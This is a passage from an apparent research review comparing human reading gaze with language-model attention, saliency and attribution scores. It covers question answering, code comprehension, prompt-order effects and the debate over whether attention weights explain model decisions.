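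Using regression instead of within-sentence correlation changed the ranking of the methods. For Dutch, first-layer attention accounted for 53% of the variance in human reading times, last-layer attention for 51% and saliency for 27%. The researchers infer that saliency has a less linear relationship with reading time. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why last-layer attention rose to nearly match first-layer attention. It probably did so because the regression pooled words from sentences of 1 to 60 words, which inflates the fit of any attention score that sums to one within a sentence. Word length and frequency, which don't depend on sentence length, together accounted for only 16% of the variance.

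In *Eye Gaze and Self-attention*, Bensemann, Peng and colleagues (2022) took 31 versions of 11 transformers, without fine-tuning them on any reading task, and compared every layer with gaze from six collections. The first layer had the highest correlation in 66% of cases. When another layer was best, the first layer's correlation was only 0.055 lower on average. Larger versions of a model didn't agree better with readers than smaller ones. More accurate models often agreed less, and the original BERT agreed best in seven of the nine sets of readings.

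They averaged the weights of a word's tokens, while Morger and colleagues added them up. Extra weight for long words can therefore explain only part of the first layer's success. More likely, reading time and first-layer attention both depend largely on the individual word. First-layer attention can't use what a word means in its sentence, because the model hasn't yet combined information across words. It can still link a question word to the same word in the passage, but it is poorly suited to recognizing an answer that requires inference.

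Bensemann and colleagues used the movie plots of Sood and colleagues, among other texts. XLNet's last layer correlated with gaze at 0.43 on the hard plots and 0.33 on the easy ones, but the correlation was no longer significant when the researchers calculated each word's share over the paragraph instead of the sentence. Bensemann and colleagues present these figures as an apparent departure from the −0.16 that Sood and colleagues reported, although that number measured something else. The difference between the sentence and paragraph results is another sign that sentence length contributes to the high correlations. Sentence length presumably also inflates their best result, 0.82 for a novel.

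When the question was on the screen, agreement fell sharply. For the ZuCo sentences in which people looked for a relation, first-layer correlations were between 0.29 and 0.35 for all types of model, compared with 0.72 for BERT on ordinary comprehension. Bensemann and colleagues suggest that attention weights match ordinary reading better than a search for information. Agreement also fell on the 48 repeated sentences, which supports this, but only from 0.69 to 0.62. On the relation task, Bensemann's team got 0.32 from the first layer of BERT, while Brandl and colleagues got 0.55, although both pooled all the words. The readers, sentences and model were the same, so the difference must come from how each team processed the data, perhaps from how they merged tokens or whether they left out the first and last token of each sentence. This difference is as large as many of those between extraction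 methods.

Brandl and colleagues (2024) also count a 2023 study of reading tasks by Fariz Ikhwantri and colleagues among those that found clear correlations between gaze and first-layer attention, attention flow or gradient-based scores. Such studies are still few, and *Interpreting Reading and Writing Process of Neural Models using Eye-gaze Information* (Ikhwantri, 2024) describes the relationship between model and human behavior on practical language tasks as largely unexplored.

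### Can webcam gaze replace marked answers?

Researchers often judge attribution methods by how well the methods identify rationales, the words that annotators marked as supporting the answer. Marking rationales takes extra work, and the instructions affect what annotators mark. Gaze could be an alternative, because people produce it just by doing the task. Brandl and colleagues (2024) examined this for question answering, using the webcam recordings from *WebQAmGaze* (Ribeiro, Brandl and colleagues, 2023).

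Participants read a question and then a short encyclopedia text, pressed the spacebar as soon as they found the answer, and typed it in. The texts came from XQuAD, a translated collection of questions whose answers are spans of the text. The analysis covers 126 readers of English, 51 of Spanish and 19 of German. The texts averaged 80 to 97 tokens, and the marked answers, which served as rationales, averaged about two or three.

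The researchers fine-tuned four multilingual relatives of BERT and RoBERTa in each language, and kept only the questions that a model answered at least roughly correctly. They then calculated how well each score picked out the marked answer. As before, a ROC-AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect:

| Score | ROC-AUC for the marked answer |
| --- | --- |
| Attention (first layer, last layer or rollout) | mostly below 0.65 |
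| Human gaze | 0.59 to 0.73 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.67 to 0.96 |

LRP clearly agreed best with gaze, but the task gives it a large advantage. It works backward from the scores that mark the start and end of the answer, and residual connections link the score at each position directly to the token there. If the model has chosen the right span, LRP is likely to assign much of the relevance to it. LRP may therefore recover the answer without showing how the model found it. Readers also look at other text while searching for the answer, so there is no reason to expect their gaze to fall mainly on the answer itself.

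To test whether gaze could substitute for rationales, the researchers ranked five methods for each model and language, first by their agreement with the marked answers and then by their agreement with gaze. The methods were first-layer attention, last-layer attention, rollout, gradient times input, and LRP. The two rankings correlated significantly in nine of the 12 pairs of model and language, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.97.

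With only five methods, a rank correlation of 0.52 would be far from significant, so each calculation must have used more than five ranks. The calculations may have included a separate ranking for each of a model's three training runs. If so, the rankings aren't independent, because they share the same texts and readers, and the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

There was also a consistent difference in which methods matched gaze and rationales more closely. First-layer attention tended to do better against gaze, while the gradient-based methods tended to do better against rationales. This would be expected if first-layer attention matches the part of reading time that depends on individual words. Using gaze to choose an attribution method would partly reward the method for tracking properties of individual words, even if those properties had nothing to do with the model's answer.

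### Errors of a hundred pixels

Webcams make it hard to tell which word a person is looking at. Ribeiro and colleagues showed participants a series of points and counted how many gaze samples fell within 100 pixels of each. On average, 32% did, even after the researchers cut the sample from 600 participants to 353 by excluding those with too many wrong answers, very slow recordings or other problems. On their screens, the word "in" was 48 pixels wide and "competitive" was 150, with lines about 72 pixels apart, so an error of 100 pixels can move a fixation to another word or another line.

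Webcam errors spread the time spent on an answer over the words around it, which should lower the ROC-AUC for gaze. Results from two small extra groups are consistent with this. Nineteen unpaid volunteers had better calibration than the paid participants on the same texts, and their gaze identified the answer with a median ROC-AUC of 0.77 to 0.81, the highest of any group. Motivation could also explain some of their advantage. In the other group, ten people used the same laptop under the same lighting, but calibration still ranged from 11% to 70%, averaging 20% for people with glasses and 54% for those without. In the main data, however, removing the recordings with the worst calibration raised the ROC-AUC only slightly, so webcam error may not be the main limit.

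### Readers who stop at the answer

The instruction to press the spacebar creates a different problem. If people stop reading once they find the answer, they spend little or no time on the words after it. The answer then stands out from those words even if people looked at it no longer than at the words before it.

A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Someone reading a 100-word text with a one-word answer spends the same time on every word and stops after the answer. If the answer is word 10, it gets as much time as each of the nine words before it and more than the 90 after it, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.95. If it is word 90, the ROC-AUC is 0.55. The average over all positions is 0.75, higher than the 0.59 to 0.73 for real readers. Real readers don't read so evenly, and the webcam adds errors, but stopping after the answer could by itself produce scores as high as theirs,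 without any extra attention to the answer.

Brandl and colleagues suspected such an effect and divided the English texts into four groups by the position of the answer. Gaze was a weaker guide to the answer the later it appeared, as expected if readers stop early. They suggest that reading patterns are more spread out when people have to read further.

Readers stopping early also affects the comparison with models. An encoder processes the whole text, including any sentence after the answer that supports it or makes another candidate less plausible. A method that correctly gives weight to such a sentence would agree less with people who never read it. One remedy is to compare only the words up to the end of the answer. People would have had a chance to read all of them, and the answer would have to stand out from words they had actually looked at.

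Gaze may still be worth collecting alongside rationales because it contains information they lack. In all three languages, people who spent longer on a text were more likely to answer incorrectly, with correlations between reading time and accuracy ranging from −0.23 in English to −0.54 in German. A marked answer doesn't show how hard the question was. Before webcam gaze can replace rationales, though, it needs to be checked against better recordings. OneStop would allow this because it has marked critical spans and laboratory gaze from people who knew the question. Its answers also rarely appear word for word in the text, so an attribution method couldn't succeed just by pointing to the span the model chose as its output.

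## Language models that generate their answers

Most chatbots that people use for questions about documents are decoder-only models, which generate an answer one token at a time. Few studies have compared these models' attention with human gaze during question answering. The most direct one recorded programmers' gaze as they answered questions about code, and used models from around 2022. No such study appears to exist for the strongest current models, whose developers do not release the weights.

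### What can depend on the question

In a decoder-only model, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, a restriction known as causal masking. In every layer, the vector at position t is therefore a function of the tokens up to that point:

h_t = f(x_1, …, x_t)

Suppose the prompt is "The bridge opened in 1932", followed by either "When did the bridge open?" or "What opened in 1932?" The passage words have the same vectors and the same attention weights among themselves for both questions. Only the attention from the question and answer tokens can shift toward the date for the first question and toward the bridge for the second.

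Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, located a similar effect by copying internal states between a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to be an assistant. Several base models were bad at judging whether negated statements were true, although a simple classifier could recover the correct answer from their internal states. The further training corrected the models' answers. In earlier layers, the correction came partly from the statement's positions, but by the middle layers it was in the positions after the statement, so examining the statement's own tokens there would not have revealed it.

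When the question follows the paragraph, the attention weights that paragraph words assign to each other can't reflect the question. These weights make up most of the total if researchers average the weight each paragraph word receives from all later tokens, because paragraphs are usually much longer than questions. In OneStop, the average paragraph has 109 words and the average question has ten. The weights assigned by the question and answer tokens are therefore better to compare with gaze.

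Putting the question first removes this limit, because every passage token can then draw on it. This order also more closely matches a question preview. Ling and Fyshe (2026), in *Investigating Task Modulation in Reading Through Large Language Models*, gave several models the same sentences with prompts for six different tasks. The words' vectors differed between tasks but shared more than 60% of their information even in the last layers. In a decoder-only model, such differences can arise only if the instructions come before the sentence. The study has no gaze data, so it can't show whether the changes resemble those in human readers.

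### The order that resembles a preview gives worse answers

People with a preview answered more accurately in both OneStop and Hahn and Keller's experiment. For decoder-only models, the effect goes the other way. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 of them, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four collections of multiple-choice questions, including the middle-school and high-school parts of RACE:

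| Order of the prompt | Can the passage's vectors depend on the question? | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passage, question, options | no | 69.3% |
| Question, options, passage | yes | 54.5% |
| Question, options, passage, options again | yes | 62.8% |

The models did hardly better with the question and options before the passage than with no passage at all. *It Is Not About What You Say* (2024) had already compared question-first and passage-first orders for reading comprehension, and *Asking Again and Again* (2024) cites it for the finding that putting the passage first works better.

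Ok and Lee attribute the gap to causal masking. If the options come before the passage, the model computes their vectors without any information from the passage, and must compare options and passage at the final position. Several tests support this explanation. Copying the options' vectors from a passage-first run into a question-first run raised accuracy by 6.0 points. The gap was only 2.3 points in Flan-T5, whose encoder processes the whole prompt in both directions, and close to zero in Dream, a language model that also lets tokens attend to later ones. It was also close to zero in BERT and its relatives, but these models seem to have answered near chance, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

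The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The final position can draw on the whole prompt in either order, and in the question-first order the passage's vectors can already reflect the question. When Ok and Lee blocked the options from drawing on the passage in passage-first prompts, accuracy fell to 42.5%. This is well below the 54.5% for question-first prompts, where the options can't draw on the passage either, so blocking probably disrupted the models in other ways too. Unfamiliarity with the question-first order may also lower accuracy. Ok and Lee reject this because five worked examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, but five examples are very few compared with a model's training.

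The question-first prompts also include the answer options, which people usually don't see when they preview a question. However, the passage-first order still did better when ten of the models wrote their own answers to SQuAD questions without options. *Asking Again and Again* includes a prompt with the question both before and after the passage, which is closer to what Zou and colleagues showed their readers.

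The order of the passage and question matters much less when a model reasons before it answers. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, answered 87.4% of the questions correctly with the passage first and 75.5% with the question first. When Ok and Lee told it to think step by step, the gap fell from 11.8 points to 2.0. Every token of the reasoning can draw on the passage, question and options together. This is a bit like a person rereading the text after learning the question, so the best human data for a passage-first prompt may be eye movements during rereading. Zou and colleagues recorded such rereading in their experiment without a preview, but it was very brief.

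The prompt order also changes how important the passage appears to be. Using gradient times input, Ok and Lee found that the passage received 80% of the total attribution when it came first and 34% when it came last. A comparison with gaze should therefore report the prompt order and ideally try both orders.

### Attention sinks and the advantage of early words

Causal masking gives early words more weight on average, even if a head divides its weight evenly among the available tokens. If each word of the bridge sentence is one token, "The" gives all its weight to itself, "bridge" gives half to each of the first two words, and so on. From first to last, the words receive average weights of 0.46, 0.26, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04. The date receives the least, although the readers in the earlier example spent 42% of their time on it. Averaging only over the tokens that could give a word any weight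 reduces the gap, but "The" still gets more than twice the share of "1932".

Attention sinks make the problem worse. Since softmax weights must sum to one, a head with nothing useful to retrieve often puts the excess weight on punctuation or on the first token, which every later token can attend to. Suppose a head gives the five words weights of 0.79, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.13. The Pearson correlation between these weights and the readers' attention is −0.21, but it rises to 0.96 if we leave the first word, "The," out of both distributions.

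Both numbers are correct. The second is more useful for finding out whether the head gives more weight to the same content words as people do, but it describes only a fifth of the head's weight. Removing the first word also discards any real attention to it, and people do read first words. If the input begins with a special start token or with instructions, the attention sink may fall there instead, and the same head could look much more human-like just because of what came before the passage.

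Wu and colleagues removed the attention sink before comparing models with one another because it can dominate the measured differences. This reduced the average weight on the first word in DeepSeek from 79% to 15%. However, their regressions on eye movements used all word pairs, including those with the first word.

### Llama and BERT on the same sentences

Mouratidi and Poesio (2025), in *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, come closest to comparing a recent decoder with readers who knew what to look for. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, BERT, and the ZuCo recordings of people reading for comprehension or looking for a particular relation. Both models received instructions like those given to the participants, placed before each sentence. These are average Spearman correlations over several eye-movement measures:

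| Score | BERT, ordinary reading | BERT, finding relations | Llama, ordinary reading | Llama, finding relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention in the best layer | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.40 | similar |
| Attention flow | 0.74 | 0.62 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Gradient-based saliency | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Attention flow was the best method for BERT and the worst for Llama. For Llama, Mouratidi and Poesio adapted the method to causal masking and reduced the weight of early tokens, which they suspect diluted the signal. Llama's ordinary attention weights did improve predictions of eye movements beyond those based on word length, frequency and surprisal.

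They suggest that Llama's attention matches readers' attention less closely than BERT's does because Llama learned to predict the next token, whereas BERT learned to fill in gaps using the words on both sides. Llama is also about 70 times larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of size. I suspect the scoring also explains part of the difference, because each word's score was the average weight it received from all the other words, which favors early words in a decoder.

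Mouratidi and Poesio conclude that the models can't reproduce the selective attention of people searching for a relation. The experiment doesn't fully test this, because the models only processed the text. The comparison didn't include answer tokens, where much of the selection would probably happen. In *Transformer Attention vs Human Attention in Anaphora Resolution*, Kozlova, Akhmetgareeva and colleagues (2024) recorded 100 Russian speakers answering yes-or-no questions about what a pronoun referred to. They used only encoder layers because decoder layers can't draw on later words.

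### Programmers answering questions about code

In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) compared decoders with people during question answering. They recorded 92 sessions in which 25 software developers answered questions about short programs in an ordinary code editor. The study used five programs in three programming languages, with three questions per program. One question was what could happen if a program left out a call to a function that sorts three values.

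The models were CodeGen, with 16 billion parameters, and InCoder and GPT-J, with 6 billion each. They received the same files as the developers, with the code first and the question at the end, so their vectors for the code couldn't depend on the question. The developers could look at the question whenever they liked. Almost 70% of the developers' answers were at least partly correct, compared with 36 to 39% of the models' answers.

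The researchers scored each token by taking the largest attention weight over all layers and heads, then averaging over the later tokens. The Spearman correlation between these scores and the time developers spent looking at each part of the file was 0.22 for CodeGen, 0.20 for InCoder and 0.04 for GPT-J, which was trained mainly on ordinary text. These figures compare single model runs with single developers, so they would probably be higher against the average of several developers. For InCoder, agreement was higher when both the model and the developer were right than when both were wrong. The other two models showed no significant difference.

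The researchers also tried to predict where a developer would look next. Their method, follow-up attention, treats successive layers a little like successive fixations. For tokens i and j, it calculates the cosine similarity between the weights from later tokens to i in one layer and the weights from the same tokens to j in the neighboring layer. If the weights from three later tokens are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 for a function call, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6 for the function's definition in the neighboring layer, the similarity is 0.98. If the weights for the definition were 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, it would be 0.32. The method adds up these similarities over all pairs of neighboring layers.

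Paltenghi and colleagues measured human attention by how soon a developer looked at one place after looking at another, and for how long, correcting for the tendency to stay nearby. They compared whole lines, partly because models give weight to punctuation and line breaks in ways that people don't. CodeGen's follow-up attention matched 47% of a developer's top three next lines, compared with 42.3% for another developer's session. The abstract describes this as predicting the next line with 47% accuracy, but that would be harder than matching lines within a top three. By rank correlation, however, developers agreed more with one another (0.56) than with the model (0.49).

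It isn't surprising that a model can beat a single colleague on one measure, because one session of about five minutes gives a noisy estimate of which lines belong together, whereas the model scores every pair. Follow-up attention also worked well using only the earliest layers, which suggests that it mostly captures general links in the code, such as repeated names, rather than what a particular question requires. Each program has three questions, so the dataset would allow a direct check. If the model's scores for one question predicted the eye movements for another question about the same program equally well, the question would explain little of the agreement.

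In *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, Su and McMillan (2026) trained a smaller code model's last-layer attention to match programmers' gaze. The model's attention therefore agrees with people's because it was trained on their eye movements, and its input includes the words they fixated. The programmers were also summarizing code or looking for bugs, not answering questions.

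### OneStop and closed models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare a decoder's attention with the gaze of people who saw the full question before reading. The data exist, since half of OneStop's readers had this preview. Hadar and colleagues used these data to test whether language models, including Gemini 3 Pro, could work out the reader's question, but they didn't compare the models' attention with gaze.

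One of Hadar's simpler methods could be adapted to compare reading times with Llama's attention weights. It calculates how similar each word is to each of the paragraph's three possible questions, then picks the question whose similarities best match the reader's times. One could replace the similarities with the attention weights that Llama assigns under each question. If the weights reflect reading for a purpose, the reader's actual question should give the best match. Word length couldn't explain that result, because the paragraph is the same for all three questions. Two of the questions also share a critical span, so the test could show whether attention captures more than the location of the answer.

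Researchers could compare attention weights with human reading only in open models, because the interfaces of closed models didn't expose the weights, as Paltenghi and colleagues noted in 2022. The studies by Ok and Lee and by Hadar's team include Gemini, and Su and McMillan compare their model with GPT-5 and Claude at predicting the order of fixations. All of these results come from the models' outputs.

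### Ordinary reading without a question

The remaining evidence from 2026 comes from people who read without looking for an answer. Wu and colleagues used eye-tracking and brain-scan recordings of 52 adults reading sentences from science articles. They compared three language models with vision-language models built from them, giving all six only text. The vision-language model's attention predicted backward eye movements (regressions) better than the language model's for Qwen2 (p = 0.007) and DeepSeek (p = 0.002), but the difference between Mistral and its counterpart Idefics2 was not significant (p = 0.17).

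The advantage is small, at 0.15 percentage points of explained variance in a smaller Qwen2 pair. It can't be credited to images alone, because the vision-language models were also trained on much more text. For brain activity, measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the two versions were practically equivalent in all three pairs. In the Qwen2 and DeepSeek pairs, the vision-language version did relatively better on sentences with more visual content, but visual content explained only 2 to 3% of the variation between sentences.

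Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, studied a language model without standard attention weights. Mamba goes through a text from left to right and updates a memory at each token. Simplified to a single number h, the update is

h_t = r^Δ_t · h_{t−1} + Δ_t · b_t · x_t

where x_t is the input, b_t is an input weight and r, between zero and one, sets how well the memory lasts. The timestep Δ_t depends on the token. If r is 0.5, a timestep of 0.1 keeps 93% of the old memory, while a timestep of 2 keeps only 25% and takes in more of the new token. The researchers interpret the timestep as processing time, although the computer doesn't actually spend longer on tokens with larger timesteps.

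In the Natural Stories corpus, where 181 people pressed a key to read each word, timesteps from the best of 64 layers explained 22% of the variance in reading time, and surprisal from GPT-2 explained 21%. But much of this overlaps with word length, frequency and position, which together explained about 49%. Adding the timesteps raised that to 51% at most.

On the half of OneStop without a preview, timesteps alone explained at most 4% of the variance in gaze duration. The layers that did best on Natural Stories weren't especially good there. Yamamoto and colleagues speculate that key-press readers have to remember earlier words, while people with the whole paragraph in view can look back at them.

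Prompt order also affects Mamba, which has no attention weights. Ok and Lee found a gap of 18.5 points between prompt orders in FalconMamba, a 7-billion-parameter version that also can't revise its processing of earlier words when the passage arrives. Researchers could use the preview half of OneStop to test whether putting the question first makes Mamba's timesteps larger on the words that people with a preview read for longer.

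## Why agreement between gaze and attention is hard to interpret

When a model's attention weights agree with reading times, it is tempting to conclude that the model and its readers processed the text in a similar way. Whether this follows depends partly on which simpler explanations the researchers ruled out. The table lists the main text-based comparisons with their control variables:

| Study | Task | Readers | Model | Word score | Measure | Controls | Result |
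| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hahn and Keller, Dundee corpus | ordinary reading | 10 | NEAT | fixation probability | fixations predicted correctly | length and frequency as rival predictors | 63.7%, against 68.4% for length |
| Hahn and Keller, news stories | finding a missing name | 20 | NEAT | fixation probability | regression | surprisal, length, position, word type | predicts gaze duration and skipping |
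| Sood and colleagues | multiple choice on movie plots | about 5 per text | LSTM, CNN, XLNet | word-stage weights or last-layer maximum | divergence against number of correct models | none | −0.73, −0.72, −0.16 |
| Malmaud and colleagues | multiple choice on news paragraphs | 269 | RoBERTa | trained output, not attention | gain in accuracy | other training targets | 2.1 points, against 1.4 for similarity to the question |
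| Zou and colleagues | multiple choice on exam passages | 25 per passage | BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa | regression on 144 heads | Pearson correlation | length, frequency, surprisal, position, relevance | 0.5, or 0.2 after all controls |
| Brandl and colleagues, 2022 | finding relations in sentences | 12 | BERT | last-layer average or attention flow | Spearman correlation | frequency as a rival predictor | 0.09 or 0.61, against 0.46 for frequency |
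| Mouratidi and Poesio | finding relations in sentences | 12 | Llama 3.1 | best layer | Spearman correlation | length, frequency and surprisal, in a separate regression | about 0.4 |
| Paltenghi and colleagues | questions about code | 25 | CodeGen | follow-up attention | Spearman correlation | tendency to look nearby | 0.49, against 0.56 between developers |

Almost all of these studies reduce reading to one number per word or line and test whether it correlates with a number from the model. Three of the groups also varied whether people knew the question in advance, but none of them measured whether a different question about the same text shifts people's gaze and the model's attention toward the same words. Such a shift would be the hardest result to explain by word length and position, because they stay the same when the question changes.

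The last column mixes several kinds of measurement, which accounts for some of the apparent conflicts. The gap between 0.09 and 0.61 comes from the extraction method alone. XLNet's −0.16 concerns its accuracy, not how well its weights match reading times, and XLNet made too few errors for a strong correlation. After Zou's team removed the linear effects of length, frequency, surprisal and position, a correlation of 0.3 remained. This may be a stronger result than the 0.61 for attention flow, because no such effects had been removed from that figure and word frequency alone reached 0.46.

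The readers' task is another difference. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which compares attention with people's gaze on chatbot responses, notes that studies disagree about the effect of matching a model's training task to the readers' task.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Agreement with gaze can help explain a model's answer only if the model's attention weights are faithful, meaning they show which words the answer depended on. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested faithfulness in recurrent networks with a single attention layer. The tasks included bAbI, a set of short artificial stories with questions, and questions about CNN articles from the same collection that Hahn and Keller used to train NEAT.

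One group of researchers reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, words with more weight should also matter more by other measures. They used two such measures, the gradient and the change in output after deleting the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the CNN questions, τ between attention and gradients was 0.20, meaning the two agreed on about 60% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Between attention and the effect of deleting a word, τ was 0.16.

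The correlation with gradients rose to 0.48 when the network processed each word separately before the attention layer. This suggests that the main problem was the recurrent part, which mixes information from neighboring words into each word's vector. But networks without the recurrent part were much worse at question answering.

Part of the weak correlation may be noise. The CNN articles averaged 761 tokens, and most pairs of words in them are two irrelevant words, so it hardly matters which ranks higher. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that gradient and deletion measures generally agreed much better with each other than either did with attention.

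In their second test, they changed the weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output almost unchanged. In one movie review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". The alternative weights highlighted "was", and the network still classified the review as negative with the same confidence. Jain and Wallace concluded that one can't say the network made its prediction because it attended to "waste".

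Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran a related test on text classifiers rather than question-answering models. When they set the largest weight in the final attention layer to zero and rescaled the others, the decision changed in only about 9 to 14% of cases in their main networks, where this layer usually distributed attention over ten sentences or fewer. They then removed items one by one, from the highest weight down, until the decision changed. For 10 of 16 networks, removing items in order of gradient instead changed the decision with fewer removals in more than half of the cases. They describe attention as a noisy predictor of importance.

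Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so it wouldn't have produced the weights that someone inserts afterwards, separately for each text. Finding another set of weights that gives the same output also doesn't make the original explanation false.

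They proposed four tests and applied them to classifiers with two possible labels:

- **Even weights.** They trained networks with the attention fixed to be the same for every word. On news topics, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention can't explain much in a network that hardly needs it.
- **Retraining.** They trained the same network from different random starting points to find out how much the weights vary anyway. For one medical task they varied a lot, which makes the altered weights less surprising.
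- **Reuse.** They gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On movie reviews, this network scored 0.863 with even weights, 0.888 when it learned its own and 0.905 with those of the recurrent network.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole network to give the same outputs as the original with different attention. This worked, but its weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, and on movie reviews they lowered the simpler network's score to 0.700.

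The reuse test is good evidence that the attention weights contain information about which words matter. But the adversary shows that a network can produce similar outputs with quite different attention weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this as a reason for caution.

### What the dispute means for question answering

Wiegreffe and Pinter left question answering to later work, so there is less evidence about it. Attention probably matters more there than in classification. A negative review may be negative in every sentence, whereas the answer to a question is often in a few words among hundreds, and uniform weights would give those words little influence. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that shuffling the weights disturbed the outputs more on the CNN questions than on the classification tasks. In Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, the altered weights also tended to move to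 another occurrence of the correct word, so the explanation they gave wasn't very different from the original.

In a recurrent question-answering network, the attention weights probably affect the answer, but they identify positions rather than the words that supplied the information. The Stanford Attentive Reader is such a network, and its weights hardly matched human reading times on the exam passages. A model's attention can thus matter for its answers without resembling human reading. The input-reduction test on BERT found the opposite mismatch, as the scores were human-like but did poorly at identifying the words the model needed.

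Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguish faithful explanations, which describe what the model did, from plausible ones, which make sense to people but may not describe what the model did. Agreement with gaze is mainly evidence of plausibility. If a model's weights fall on the words where people look, a heatmap of those weights will seem convincing, even if the model didn't use those words to reach its answer.

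### Newer tests on language models

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, offer the best case for using attention weights in current architectures. They hid random halves of a text from a language model and measured how this changed the probability of its original response. They then learned a coefficient θ_h for each attention head, so that the score

s_i = Σ_h θ_h a_ih

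predicts the effect of hiding word i, where a_ih is the average weight that the response's tokens give to the word in head h. Learning the coefficients took 2,000 examples with 32 random deletions each. After that, the method needed no further deletions for a new text.

The tests used three question-answering datasets and one of news summaries, with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini. The learned scores predicted the effects of deletion about as well as methods that make many deletions for every new text. Simply averaging the heads did quite badly for Phi-3.5-mini. For one question about a football player's shortest field goal, one head gave high weight to the three distances, while two others gave it to apparently unrelated words. On HotpotQA, where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant, keeping only the highest-scoring passages improved the answers.

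The formula has the same form as the regression that Zou and colleagues fitted to reading times, but its coefficients identify the heads that predict what the response depends on, rather than where people look. Fitting both to the same model and comparing the coefficients would show whether the same heads are important in each. If they are, people are probably looking at words the model uses. Otherwise, a good fit to reading times would reveal little about the answers.

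*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives one reason for caution, because it found nearly identical attention when a model followed an instruction and when it failed to. The model was told not to use a certain word and sometimes used it anyway. When the word was an especially natural choice, its mention in the instruction got an average of 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes, and the words "Do not" got 0.6% in both. These figures average over all heads, so they could hide a few heads that behaved differently, but many comparisons with gaze average over heads too.

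In the other study, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention and found little effect on the models' predictions. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* describes how they added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax. At the highest setting, the average weight on such tokens five positions back rose by 16 to 24%, for example from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The predictions of that model and GPT-2 didn't improve. Those of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters seemed to get worse, and a fourth model's gains and losses roughly canceled out.

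People usually skip short function words, so this change presumably made the models' attention less human-like without consistently affecting the models' predictions. The evidence is limited because the task was predicting ordinary text and each Llama model had only two runs. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the rise in attention only at short distances, although they measured its effects at longer ones too.

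### What a long fixation can mean

Reading times are also an imperfect measure of what matters to a reader, because they reflect difficulty too. Sood and colleagues quote Just and Carpenter's list of what makes processing harder, which includes rare words but also integrating information from important clauses and drawing inferences at the end of a sentence.

Sood and colleagues use Just and Carpenter's theory in two ways that don't fit together well. They interpret short looks at pronouns as a sign that people resolve them easily, but when they compare people with models, they treat the time spent on a word as a sign of its importance for the answer. By the first interpretation, a pronoun could be essential to the answer and still get little time. In their conclusion, they leave separating a word's importance from the effort of processing it to future work.

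Suppose a reader is asked when a bridge opened, and the text contains the words "cantilevered" and "1932". The reader may spend 350 milliseconds on "cantilevered", because it is long and rare, and 220 on "1932", which is easy to read and answers the question. A model that gives more weight to "1932" would match the reader's gaze less closely, even though the reader also got the answer from that word. Comparing readers with and without a question preview, as Malmaud and colleagues did, helps separate the effects of a word's relevance and its difficulty.

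Readers also process many of the words they skip. If someone processes "in" while fixating on "opened" for 250 milliseconds, the eye tracker assigns all of that time to "opened" and none to "in".

A reading time of zero can mean that a word was irrelevant, that it was easy to recognize without a direct look, or that the reader guessed it from context. For example, people often skip the word "not" because it is short and common, even in a sentence where it reverses the answer. If a model gives "not" a high weight, that weight won't match the gaze data, even though the reader may also have taken the word into account.

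Readers' eyes also move on from a word before they have finished processing it. Mielczarek and Kallmeyer estimate this delay from the Provo eye-tracking data in *Aggregated Transformer Attention Measures Predict Reading Times Beyond Surprisal*. They measure regression-path time, which runs from when a reader first reaches a word to when they first move past it. An increase of one standard deviation in a word's surprisal was associated with 8.1 milliseconds more on that word, 4.7 more on the next word and 2.3 more on the one after that. Nearly half of the total effect was on later words, which contradicts a strict version of the immediacy assumption.

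In a word-by-word comparison, this delay appears as disagreement, even when the model gives the most weight to the words the reader found hardest. Comparing phrases or sentences reduces the problem but loses detail. Researchers can also predict each word's reading time from the attention to that word and the words before it.

### Causes that affect both measures

Delays and skipped words tend to lower agreement, but other factors can raise it even when people and models don't use the text in similar ways. Word length, position, frequency and predictability can all do this. Length and position presumably explain why even untrained transformers predicted reading times on the exam passages. Frequency can raise agreement because people read rare words more slowly and tokenizers tend to split them. Predictability can raise it because people also slow down at words that are hard to predict, and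 a model trained to fill in missing words can benefit from drawing on those words.

Here is a made-up example in which word length is the only connection between the two scores:

| Word | Letters | Reading time | Attention weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 3 | 100 ms | 4% |
| was | 3 | 100 ms | 8% |
| old | 3 | 140 ms | 4% |
| new | 3 | 140 ms | 8% |
| completed | 9 | 300 ms | 17% |
| engineers | 9 | 300 ms | 21% |
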